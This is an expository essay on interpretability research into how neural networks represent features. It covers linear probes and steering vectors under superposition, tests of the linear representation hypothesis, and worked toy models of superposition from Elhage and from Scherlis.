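Garg and colleagues apply Alon's theorem to every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features. With $k = 50$ and a million features, each group has about 4,975 features and must contain an interfering pair. They then treat the features as points and draw a line between each interfering pair. Since every group of this size contains a line, Turán's theorem, a result about how many lines such a diagram can have, implies that there are enough lines for at least one probe to respond noticeably to $2k$ other features, or 100 here. At least half of those responses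 have the same sign. If 50 features whose responses share a sign are active together and the probe's own feature is absent, the interference adds up to more than $\epsilon$, which contradicts the assumption that the probe was accurate.

A real neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as the ReLU. These steps help with small codes such as $h = f_1 - f_2$, but Garg and colleagues prove that the growth is still nearly quadratic when the readings must be correct for every combination of $k$ features.

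That makes the linear bounds more relevant to networks than those for basis pursuit, which no single neuron could carry out. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) go further in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, arguing that a transformer, the usual design for a language model, must store features linearly because it passes information through linear steps. But their definition requires a feature to be readable through such a step, so the argument doesn't rule out features in other formats. When they gave a small transformer a nonlinear output stage, it learned a division task with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on its activations got about 20%.

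### An example, and why it is not a forecast

Suppose 50 features out of a million are active, and set all the unknown constants to one. With natural logarithms, the bounds come to:

| Decoder | Bound on the width | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basis pursuit, sufficient | $k\log(m/k)$ | about 495 |
| Linear, necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | about 6,300 |
| Linear, sufficient | $k^2\log m$ | about 34,500 |

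The numbers don't support the conclusion that a large language model's layers, which have thousands of neurons, have room for a million features but not for a million that linear probes can read. That conclusion assumes that the constants are one, which they aren't. For a million features at a tolerance of 0.1, the random construction needs $4k^2\ln m/\epsilon^2$ neurons, which is about 13.8 million, while giving every feature its own neuron would take a million.

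The lower bound has a similar problem, because it applies only when the tolerance is greater than $\sqrt{5}\,k^{3/2}/\sqrt{m}$. That is about 0.79 here, and a probe that can be wrong by 0.79 cannot distinguish an absent feature from a present one. Garg and colleagues prove another version for probes that only have to decide whether a feature is on or off. This version does cover 50 features out of a million, but its constant is also unknown.

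Nobody knows $k$ or $m$ for a real model either. The last figure in the table depends much more on the number of active features than on the total number of features. Raising the total from a million to a billion would increase the figure only from 34,500 to about 51,800. With a million features, the same formula gives about 1,400 if 10 are active and about 553,000 if 200 are.

These bounds are for the worst case, so they require accurate readings even for a combination of $k$ features whose overlaps all push a probe in the same direction. With random directions, overlaps usually have mixed signs and largely cancel. Each is about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, so $k$ of them typically add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$ rather than $k/\sqrt{d}$. A cleverer arrangement would not reduce the average overlap by much. Shi and colleagues give a bound for the case where features far outnumber neurons, in which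 the mean squared overlap of unit-length directions cannot be much below $1/d$.

For 50 active features, a typical error of 0.1 therefore takes 5,000 neurons, whereas the random construction's guarantee requires 13.8 million. Suppose a probe counts a feature as present whenever its reading is above 0.5. At a width of 5,000, a million such probes would produce roughly one false alarm for every three or four inputs. At a width of 495, they would produce about 58,000 false alarms on every input, though only 50 features are present. Linear reading therefore still needs a much wider layer than the basis-pursuit figure in the table, but the width it needs on ordinary inputs is far below what the worst-case theorems require. Real features also tend to occur together, which could make the interference better or worse than in these estimates, which assume random directions.

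### Two directions for one feature

Garg and colleagues show that a feature's representation vector and probe vector can differ in direction far more than the probe and steering vector did in the gender example. Accurate reading requires each probe to be nearly at right angles to the other features' representation vectors. The representation vectors don't have to be at right angles to one another, and a probe doesn't have to resemble its own feature's representation vector.

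They prove this with a construction. Start with nearly perpendicular vectors $c_1, \dots, c_m$ of length 1, one per feature, and two more such vectors, $a^*$ and $b^*$. Then set

$$a_i = c_i + 3a^*, \qquad b_i = c_i + 3b^*.$$

All the representation vectors now point in nearly the same direction as each other, with a cosine of about 0.9 between any two, and the same is true of the probes. Each feature's representation vector is nearly perpendicular to its own probe, with a cosine of about 0.1. The probes still work because $a^*$ and $b^*$ are nearly perpendicular to each other and to every $c_i$, so the readings depend almost entirely on the small $c_i$ parts. By the proof's estimate, the layer has to be about 256 times wider to keep the same accuracy, but this factor does not grow with the number of features.

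Steering this layer with a probe vector works poorly. Adding the probe vector $b_i$ to the activations raises the reading for feature $i$ by about 10, but it also raises every other feature's reading by about 9. Adding $a_i$ instead raises feature $i$'s reading by about 1 and hardly changes the others.

Such arrangements are possible only if the vectors can be long. Garg and colleagues also prove that if all the representation and probe vectors have length 1 and the error is close to zero, each feature's representation vector nearly coincides with its probe vector, and different features are nearly perpendicular. Researchers can then safely speak of "the" direction for a feature, but they have to check the lengths first.

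Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that lengths and angles depend on the coordinates. Suppose someone doubles the incoming weights of the first of two ReLU neurons and halves its outgoing weights, which leaves the network's outputs unchanged. A steering vector (1, 1) then has to become (2, 1) to keep the same effect, whereas a probe (1, 1) has to become (0.5, 1) to keep the same reading. The two vectors no longer point the same way, although the network computes the same function. The angle between a probe and a steering vector is therefore a fact about that function only if researchers can justify a particular way of measuring angles.

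This affects how people should read interpretability results. A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activations from them, and researchers have wondered which set holds the true directions. Garg and colleagues answer that a feature can have one direction for detection and another for reconstruction. Two features can have similar probes even if the network doesn't store them in similar directions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a study by Arditi and others that found a single direction for a language model's refusals. In one intervention, the researchers added the vector at its full length. In another, they removed the part of the activations that lay along the vector's direction, so its length made no difference. Yao and colleagues consider both operations valid but say they rest on different assumptions about what the "direction"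 is.

### Questions 1 to 3

Garg and colleagues did not fit their theorems to measurements, so there is no tuned parameter to assess under question 1, but they also did not fix a value in advance.

On question 2, the upper bound is an existence proof, and the lower bound gives a growth rate with an unknown constant, which is the most testable part. In the best possible toy networks, doubling the number of active features should roughly double the width that basis pursuit needs and nearly quadruple the width that linear probes need, if the readings must be correct for every combination of active features. Trained networks could need more width than this without contradicting the theorem, but they could not need less.

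The theorems are weakest on question 3. In a toy model, researchers choose $k$ and $m$, but in a language model they would have to estimate both, usually with a sparse autoencoder whose settings affect the estimates.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, partly avoid this problem. They assume that a network stores sparse features linearly and that some decoder, linear or not, can recover them. They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any smaller set of equally well-behaved directions that reproduces the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at once. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, sparse autoencoders should recover more of the true features as they get larger, starting with the most common.

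From this they predict that many features in a small autoencoder will reappear in all larger ones, and that autoencoders trained on different texts will share the features common in both. They also predict that a broad feature that splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary can return in a still larger one. Researchers can test these predictions without knowing $m$, but the predictions are only qualitative, and the guarantee still depends on researchers choosing a suitable number of active features.

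## Has the linear representation hypothesis passed tests it could have failed?

Linear probes succeed so often that another success adds little evidence for the linear representation hypothesis unless the experiment could realistically have failed. Two papers from 2026, one on grammar and one on hierarchies of concepts, include comparisons whose results could have gone against the hypothesis.

### A direction for grammar

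Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, looked for a direction that separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 language models. For each model, they took the difference between its average activations on grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook. They then tested this direction as a probe on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentence pairs. Each set covers one kind of grammatical contrast, such as "these dogs like to jump" and "these dogs likes to jump".

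The null baseline was a probe built the same way, but with the labels shuffled before taking the averages. A probe passed a set only if it beat this baseline significantly and by at least 5%. If the models had no general direction for grammar, their probes would have passed hardly any of the 67 sets. Probes passed 13.4% of the sets in the smallest model, which has 14 million weights, and 94.0% in Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion.

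Other controls could also have undermined the result. "These dogs likes to jump" is grammatical until the word "likes", so a probe on the activations at "dogs" should do no better than chance, and it did no better than chance in any of the models. Because ungrammatical sentences also tend to be improbable, Li and Kim built a probe from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that only tracked probability would have fallen to chance, but the largest drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points.

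But the direction carries only part of the information. In the five strongest models, successful probes averaged 66.6% accuracy on English, compared with 50% for guessing. Shuffled labels are also a weaker baseline than a network with random weights, which could show how much of the signal comes from training. The probe's success also doesn't show that the models use this direction. In a similar study, *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found that probe scores correlate only weakly with the probabilities that models give to sentences.

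Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, tested whether models use features that seem to detect grammatical errors, and got mostly negative results. They removed sparse autoencoder features that are more active on ungrammatical sentences. If these features detect errors, removing them should make ungrammatical sentences more probable, and do so more than removing random features does, while hardly changing the probability of grammatical sentences. Across 13 grammatical phenomena and six models, all the criteria held with statistical significance for only one phenomenon, in GPT-2. Removing the features usually affected grammatical sentences too.

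Hardy and Padó suggest that the autoencoders may have failed to recover the right features. This is plausible because Li and Kim found a grammar direction in GPT-2 too. But the model might not use that direction much.

### Countries, continents and interventions

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) tested both reading and changing concepts that form trees. For example, Osaka is part of Japan, which is part of Eastern Asia, which is part of Asia. For each level, they fitted a linear map from the activations for a child, such as "Osaka", to the activations for its parent, "Japan". Running the map backwards gives a direction for "part of Japan".

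They fitted the location maps on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. If the maps had worked only on places like the ones used to fit them, the directions would have picked the right parents for places in Asia and Africa no more often than guessing. To test interventions, they took a prompt such as "Paris is part of", subtracted the direction for France from the activations and added the one for Germany. They counted the intervention as a success if Germany became more probable than France.

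These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five domains, including locations, people and organisms:

| Method | Right parent | Successful intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 39% | 16% |
| Standard linear classifier | 56% | 35% |
| Sakata and colleagues' linear map | 75% | 56% |

The linear classifier can't predict parents it has never seen, so the researchers let it train on some of the test data, which gave it an advantage. But the first two rows are rival linear methods, not null baselines. Chance accuracy also varies with the level, from one in five for continents to one in 263 for countries. Sakata and colleagues also reported each model at settings that gave high scores, which counts against them on question 1.

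In Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models Sakata and colleagues tested, the directions gave the right parent for 80% of organisms, but interventions worked in only 12% of cases. They conclude that the representations behind this model's predictions may not be linear. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports a similar gap for inflections such as tense and number. Some models compress activations into fewer dimensions in their middle layers, and steering works less well in those layers, though probes remain accurate.

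Researchers can intervene successfully on a representation and still be wrong about what it represents. In *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment*, researchers asked three language models to check arithmetic and found a subspace that could steer wrong verdicts towards correct ones. Although the subspace looked like a representation of truth, on new examples a probe for the true answer did no better than chance, while a probe for the model's own verdict was perfect.

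These experiments could have failed to find a usable direction, but most of those on grammar and hierarchies found one. That supports the weak hypothesis, that some features are directions. The hypothesis does badly on question 2 because it predicts no accuracy or success rate that researchers could compare with their measurements.

### Circles and onions

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) gives the best-known counterexample to the strong hypothesis, that all or nearly all features are directions. Engels, Michaud and colleagues clustered similar directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries and found clusters in which the days of the week lie in order around a circle, and the months form another circle. They report that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

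Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Projecting each day onto the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday, about 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and less than zero for the other four days, so a probe with a threshold of 0.8 picks out only Monday. The circle is therefore compatible with a linear probe for each day, but not with seven features in nearly perpendicular directions, because all seven days share two dimensions.

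Two one-dimensional features can also fill a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell them from a single two-dimensional feature. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently, like latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together, like directions for different dog breeds. The weekday cluster was harder to split in either way than typical clusters.

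*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the circle of weekdays is continuous or just seven separate points. If it is continuous, early times on a Tuesday might lie part of the way back to Monday. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times did move the activations in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far. Steering along the circle hardly changed the model's predicted hour, while steering along a direction outside it changed the prediction by one to two hours. Weekdays in ordinary web text also clustered around the seven points.

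Engels and colleagues reported that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, and *Manifold Steering* reports smooth changes in behaviour along such curves. Gupta and colleagues also saw fairly smooth changes when they steered at a late layer, but at layer 2 the behaviour changed in steps. Their results make the example somewhat more consistent with the linear hypothesis, because time of day varies almost at right angles to the weekday plane and each day has its own "spoke". But having a separate direction for each day still doesn't explain why the spokes are in calendar order.

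Csordás and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a more thoroughly nonlinear format. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to memorise a list of tokens and repeat it. They first expected each token to have its own linear subspace, but networks with 48 or 64 neurons distinguished the positions by magnitude, in layers that the researchers compare to an onion's. As a rough analogy, the number 372 holds three digits at different scales, and no single constant gives the middle digit of every three-digit number when multiplied by that number.

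These small networks learned no other solution, so the linear prediction failed for them. Networks with 128 neurons or more did learn linear subspaces. This suggests that a shortage of space can lead a network to store information nonlinearly, though it doesn't show that large language models do the same.

BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, set a puzzle about a text classifier that has a simpler code of this kind. Along one direction, positive values mean that a text mentions food and negative values mean that it doesn't. Values close to zero, on either side, mean that it mentions a country. A linear probe for "country" does no better than chance, but a probe that squares the value along the food direction is nearly always right. A puzzle is weak evidence about networks trained for other purposes, but it proves that a working network can use such a code.

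### Can a new definition of "feature" rescue the hypothesis?

None of these cases counts against the weak hypothesis. A defender of the strong hypothesis might reply that a feature can be a whole subspace, in which case the weekday circle counts as linear. Engels and colleagues grant that their circles are linear in this sense, but they deny that every feature is one-dimensional. In their revised version of superposition, activations are a sum of many sparse features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and the subspaces are nearly perpendicular.

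This reply can make the hypothesis impossible to refute. The whole activation space is also a subspace, so if any number of dimensions is allowed, no representation can be a counterexample. Requiring the subspace to be "low-dimensional" is supposed to prevent this, but Sakata and colleagues describe their hierarchies as occupying a relatively low-dimensional subspace of 150 to 250 dimensions. Researchers would need to set a limit before looking at the data, such as three dimensions for weekdays.

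The revised hypothesis is still testable, because it conflicts with some of the other counterexamples. In the puzzle network, "food" and "country" share one dimension, so they can't have nearly perpendicular subspaces. The onion's layers overlap in the same way. Counting any curve or surface as a feature would make the hypothesis fit these cases too, but it would leave almost nothing to test. Gupta and colleagues could test the weekday ring because they started from a more specific claim, that points between the days correspond to meaningful values.

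### Shukla's test

*Behavior Is Not Representation* (Shukla) turned the linear representation hypothesis into a formal test. If a steering vector for "French" encodes that concept, a sparse autoencoder should find the "French" feature when it decomposes the vector. Shukla took 950 concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and CryptoBench, which covers computer security, and used four steering methods to produce vectors at five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. The main measure was how often the matching feature appeared among a vector's top 20 features.

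In all 20 combinations of method and layer, this happened for at most 0.4% of concepts. After Shukla corrected for running 20 tests, no combination did significantly better than chance. Vectors from gradient training, which adjusts a vector step by step until it has the desired effect, changed the model's output most, but they were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts. Vectors from other methods seemed to line up with some features, but those features mostly concerned formatting and syntax.

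A rough calculation suggests that the sample was large enough to detect even a very weak correspondence. One public autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 directions. If Shukla's dictionaries were that size, 20 random directions would include the right one about 0.12% of the time, or for about one of the 950 concepts. Six matches among the 950 would then have beaten chance, even after the correction.

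It is harder to tell what failed, because the test assumes that the dictionary contains a correctly labelled feature for the concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives reason to doubt this, since a larger dictionary for Gemma-2-2B contains features that a smaller one lacks. The test also assumes that an autoencoder can break down a steering vector, although researchers train autoencoders on ordinary activations. For example, a vector that makes text more French and less English needs a negative amount of "English", but many autoencoders can return only zero or positive amounts.

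Even if the autoencoder passes on both counts, the negative result still relies on the assumption that the direction that changes a concept in the output is also the one the dictionary uses for that concept. Garg and colleagues proved that a feature's probe vector and representation vector can be almost perpendicular even when linear storage and linear reading both work perfectly. Shukla's result is therefore compatible with each of the 950 concepts having a direction.

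Some evidence suggests that this assumption is the weak one. *Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (2026) looked for a Bitcoin feature in Gemma 3 by decomposing a working steering vector, but did not isolate one. It did find a feature by comparing activations on different inputs, and it argues that the features that respond to a concept are rarely the ones that steer towards it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad and colleagues (2025) chose features by their effect on the output and nearly tripled the steering scores that autoencoders had previously achieved on AxBench, so the dictionaries evidently contain useful directions for steering.

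*Steering LLMs?* (2026) complicates this explanation. It also reports much better steering than the original AxBench study, but its results changed little when the measure of a feature's effect on the output was left out. Some of the earlier failures may therefore have come from the set-up.

Researchers could help settle the matter with a positive control, running the same procedure with the autoencoder's own direction for "French" as the steering vector. If the procedure didn't reliably return the "French" feature, the procedure would be at fault. If it did, the fault would more likely lie in the labels or in the assumption that steering and storage directions match. So far, Shukla has good evidence that successful steering doesn't identify a concept's feature, but much weaker evidence that the concepts aren't linear.

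### How much freedom should a decoder have?

If we responded to the counterexamples by allowing any nonlinear probe, the claim that a network represents something would be too easy to satisfy. Suppose a network with random weights produces different activations for each of a million sentences. A lookup table could then map each sentence's activations to whether the sentence is grammatical, or to any other property of the sentence. Similarly, with enough freedom in matching activations to the steps of an algorithm, someone could "find" the algorithm in a network that had learned nothing.

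Requiring a probe to be linear rules out most arbitrary labellings when there are many more examples than neurons. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, a linear probe with a bias can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 examples. With twice as many examples it can fit half of all possible labellings, and with a million it can fit almost none. A linear probe that works on a million sentences is therefore informative even before anyone tests it on new ones. Li and Kim fitted their probes on only 1,600 sentences, so their results depend on the very restricted form of the probe and on its success with new sentences.

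Linearity is a useful rule of method, whether or not it is a law about networks. Other restrictions could also work. The probe for "country" in the puzzle network needs only one square, and researchers could specify in advance that they will allow squares but nothing more complicated. They should then run the same probe on an untrained network, because a powerful decoder could pass a test on new sentences by working out the grammar itself, and the comparison would reveal this.

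### Does training have to produce directions?

A theory of why networks represent features as directions could make the linear representation hypothesis a firmer prediction, if it also predicted when they would not. According to Saurez and colleagues' summary, Jiang and others explain linear structure as a result of next-token prediction together with gradient descent's tendency to favour some solutions over others. Engels and colleagues add that the derivation assumes a model of language with hidden binary variables.

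Read broadly, this explanation implies that a network trained in the usual way won't learn a nonlinear code. Saurez and colleagues' experiment on modular division, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, tests that implication. Even with the nonlinear output stage, only some training runs arranged the numbers in a circle. Linear probes worked in all of those runs and in none of the others. So gradient descent doesn't always produce linear structure, although modular division is very different from language and may fall outside the derivation's assumptions.

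Saurez and colleagues instead trace linearity to the transformer's design. Their main theorem is that any feature a linear step can read must occupy the same subspace in every context. This rules out little, because the theorem doesn't cover features that a linear step can't read. The onion codes don't contradict it, since they occur in recurrent networks and the theorem is about transformers.

A second theorem is easier to falsify. It states that the activations for a word like "France" point in the same direction that represents France in every other context, including "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Saurez and colleagues tested this by comparing class words with indirect descriptions, separately for each attention head. In LLaMA3-8B, between 86.0% and 97.6% of heads, depending on the dataset, gave the class word a higher similarity to descriptions of its own class than to those of other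 classes. If words and descriptions were unrelated, about half would. But the theorem implies a cosine similarity of 1 between a word and its description, and a head could pass this test with a cosine of 0.12 for the word's own class and 0.10 for other classes.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* is a stronger challenge to the idea that a concept's direction stays fixed across contexts. It studies function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations on worked examples of a task and add back to make the model perform that task. For the same concept, vectors from open-ended questions and from multiple-choice questions were nearly perpendicular. The researchers also found other vectors that were more stable across formats, mostly from different attention heads. Saurez and colleagues could reply that only these stable vectors represent the concept, but to test that claim, they would need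 to identify the vectors before comparing the formats.

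## What does superposition theory predict in a toy network?

Elhage and colleagues chose the features of their 2022 toy networks, so a theorist can calculate when such a network should store more features than it has dimensions, then train networks to test the prediction.

### The model

The input is a list $x$ of $n$ feature values. Each value is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1, so a small $p$ means sparse features. The network multiplies $x$ by a matrix $W$ to get a shorter list of $m$ numbers, $h = Wx$, and tries to rebuild the input from it:

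$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

The column $W_i$ is the direction the network uses both to store feature $i$ and to read it back. The bias $b$ has one adjustable constant for each output. The loss is the sum over all features of the squared error $(x_i - x'_i)^2$ multiplied by the feature's importance $I_i$.

Elhage and colleagues also trained a linear version without the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues give its loss as roughly

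$$\sum_i I_i\,(1-\|W_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_j \cdot W_i)^2.$$

The first sum penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference. Suppose two equally important features share one dimension, with weights 1 and −1. Both are represented, but each adds 1 to the loss by interfering with the other, for a total of 2. Ignoring one feature gives a loss of only 1. Smaller weights can reduce the loss from sharing to 1 but never below it, so a linear network gains nothing from sharing. With 20 features in five dimensions, each 30% less important than the one before, the linear network kept the five most important features however sparse the features were.

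The ReLU changes this because it replaces negative outputs with zero. If only feature $i$ is active, at strength 1, the interference it causes in feature $j$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$. This is zero when the two directions point away from each other and the bias is zero. Opposite directions then cause errors only when both features are active.

### Two features in one dimension

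The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance $r$.

Suppose the network stores both in opposite directions, $W = (1, -1)$, with zero bias. Its outputs are then $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. If at most one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If the features have the values 0.7 and 0.4, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so each is too low by 0.4. The error in each output is always the smaller of the two values. For two random numbers between 0 and 1, the average square of the smaller one is

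$$\int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2(1-t)\,dt = \tfrac{1}{6}.$$

Both features are active with probability $p^2$, so sharing costs $p^2(1+r)/6$.

Alternatively, the network can copy the first feature exactly and always output the second feature's average, $p/2$. The cost is then $r$ times the variance of the second feature, $r(p/3 - p^2/4)$. Sharing is cheaper when

$$\frac{p^2(1+r)}{6} < r\left(\frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\right).$$

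Multiplying both sides by $12/p$ gives $2p(1+r) < r(4-3p)$, and therefore

$$p < \frac{4r}{2+5r}.$$

For two equally important features, the boundary is 4/7, or about 0.57. If either feature is ten times as important as the other, the boundary is 0.16, and the network would keep the more important feature if it kept only one. Sharing gives a much lower loss well below the boundary. At $p = 0.1$ and equal importance, the loss is about 0.003 with sharing and about 0.031 with only one feature kept.

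A trained network can also adjust its weights and biases, which moves the boundary upwards. These adjustments can reduce the loss from sharing but not from keeping one feature, where the first output is already exact and $h$ contains no information about the second feature. At $p = 0.6$ and equal importance, the loss is 0.12 for sharing and 0.11 for keeping one feature, but shrinking the weights to about ±0.89 and raising both biases to 0.2 reduces the loss from sharing to 0.099.

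For equally important features, the boundary disappears when the network is fully optimised. With weights of $\pm 1/\sqrt{2}$ and both biases at $p/2$, the total error without the ReLU would exactly equal the error from keeping one feature. The ReLU changes every negative output to zero, which can only reduce the error because the features are never negative. Some outputs are negative whenever $p$ is less than 1, so some version of sharing beats keeping one feature at every such $p$. A network that stored both features at $p = 0.8$ would therefore contradict the figure of 0.57, but not the idea that networks trade interference against the benefit of storing more features.

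Elhage and colleagues drew their phase diagram for this case in two ways. They calculated one version by comparing the losses from keeping the first feature, keeping the second, and storing both in opposite directions. For the empirical version, they varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01. They trained ten networks at each point, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. Both versions show abrupt changes between the three outcomes and, like the formula above, show that networks store both features only when they are sparse.

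The abrupt changes in the calculated diagram are weak evidence, because the best option on a fixed list has to switch suddenly where two options' losses cross. Training isn't restricted to a list, so the abrupt changes in the trained networks are more informative. The choice of list also matters. For three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues compared four settings but left out the triangle, in which all three features share both dimensions. They later describe the triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features.

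### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

When Elhage and colleagues put five features of differing importance into two dimensions, the arrangement depended on sparsity. With dense features, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When 80% of the values were zero, it stored the top four as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon.

To measure how much room each feature gets, they defined its dimensionality, which equals

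$$D_i = \frac{\|W_i\|^4}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In a triangle, three directions of length 1 are 120 degrees apart, so the other two features each add $(-\tfrac12)^2 = \tfrac14$ to the denominator. Each feature therefore has a dimensionality of $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$.

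They then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and estimated the average number of dimensions per feature as $m$ divided by the sum of all the squared weights. If features had simply crowded together as they became sparser, this number would have fallen smoothly. Instead it stayed near 1 and near 1/2 over ranges of sparsity. Individual features clustered at particular fractions, each of which matches a geometric shape:

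| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Each shape has its own subspace, at right angles to the others, so features interfere only with others in the same shape. Thirty dimensions can hold either 30 opposite pairs (60 features) or 15 pentagons (75 features).

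Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem of how electrons arrange themselves on a sphere as they repel one another. The ReLU also favours opposite pairs, because it removes negative interference. In $m$ dimensions, at most $2m$ directions can have no positive dot products with each other, and opposite pairs reach that limit. A network that stores more than two features per dimension therefore has some positive interference, which the ReLU alone doesn't remove. For example, neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each produces a reading of 0.31 in the other. The trained networks cut off such readings with a slight negative bias and lengthened their feature vectors to compensate.

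The fractions are exact, but Elhage and colleagues did not expect the shapes and suspect that they are at least partly peculiar to this toy model. The Thomson problem therefore helps explain the shapes only in hindsight. In a later Bayesian analysis, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for the loss and showed that, in two dimensions, regular polygons are among the points where its slope is zero.

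Training also doesn't always find the best arrangement, which is the one the theory predicts. In two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each network several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

### Capacity as a budget

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as its share of a dimension, using a formula equivalent to the one for $D_i$. The paper proves that the capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions, so a network has a limited total to divide among its features. The best allocation gives each bit of capacity to the feature where it lowers the loss most. Several features should therefore share dimensions if extra capacity for a feature brings diminishing returns, but if it brings increasing returns, some features should get a whole dimension each and the rest nothing.

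They worked this out for a network with a different task from Elhage and colleagues' model. It has to compute a single number, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is a feature's importance. Each neuron squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds up the squares and a bias. If the features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average loss is

$$(k-1)\sum_i (\|W_i\|^2 - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

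Here $k$ is the fourth moment, the average of $x_i^4$. It is large when a feature is usually close to zero and occasionally far from it. A larger $k$ increases the loss from leaving features out but doesn't change the loss from interference.

The threshold for sharing can be derived from a case with two features of importance 1 and one neuron. Representing only one feature gives a loss of $k-1$. If both features have the same squared weight $s$, the loss is $2(k-1)(s-1)^2 + 4s^2$. This is lowest at $s = (k-1)/(k+1)$, where it equals $4(k-1)/(k+1)$. This minimum is less than $k-1$ exactly when $k$ is greater than 3. Scherlis and colleagues show that the same threshold applies with any number of features and neurons. At or below it, the best network represents each feature either fully or not at all.

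For a feature that is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise uniform on an interval centred on zero, $k$ is $9/(5p)$, which exceeds 3 when $p$ is below 0.6. This threshold is close to 0.57 only by coincidence, since the tasks, nonlinearities and feature values all differ. In this network, sparsity matters only because it raises the fourth moment. A feature with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails, has $k = 6$. The theory therefore predicts that equally important features of this kind will share neurons even though they are almost never exactly zero.

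Scherlis and colleagues checked their calculation by training networks with six features and three neurons, in which one feature differed in importance from the rest. At $p = 0.2$, for instance, their formulas imply that this feature gets its own dimension if it is at least 1.82 times as important as the others, and nothing if it is at most 0.36 times as important. The diagram from trained networks resembled the calculated one, and its general shape stayed the same when they replaced squaring with ReLU or the smoother GELU.

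The threshold of 3 is a result about Scherlis and colleagues' squaring network, not a general law of superposition, because the details don't carry over to Elhage and colleagues' model. Scherlis and colleagues found a large region in Elhage and colleagues' model where a feature's capacity stays close to 1/2, presumably because of opposite pairs, whereas capacity in the squaring network changes smoothly. With six features in three dimensions, features in Elhage and colleagues' model also share dimensions when one is orders of magnitude more important than the others. Scherlis and colleagues prove that any network that uses its full capacity budget divides its features into blocks that don't interfere with each other. The squaring network puts all the shared features in one large block, while Elhage and colleagues' model has many small ones.

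### Correlated features

Interference is harmful when features are independent, because the presence of one is no evidence for the presence of the other. If two features tend to occur together, interference can be useful. For example, a text that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so if "December" slightly raises the reading for "Christmas", the change is often in the right direction.

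In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, six features came in three pairs, and the features in each pair were always active together. When the features were very sparse, the network arranged them as a hexagon with partners side by side. As the features became less sparse, each pair merged into a single direction that captured most of the pair's variation, as in principal component analysis.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 artificial features arranged in a cycle, so that neighbours tended to occur together. With fewer than six dimensions, the network placed the features in a circle. With six to ten, it placed them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it placed them all at right angles to one another. The circle contradicts a theory that treats all interference as noise, because neighbours on a circle interfere positively.

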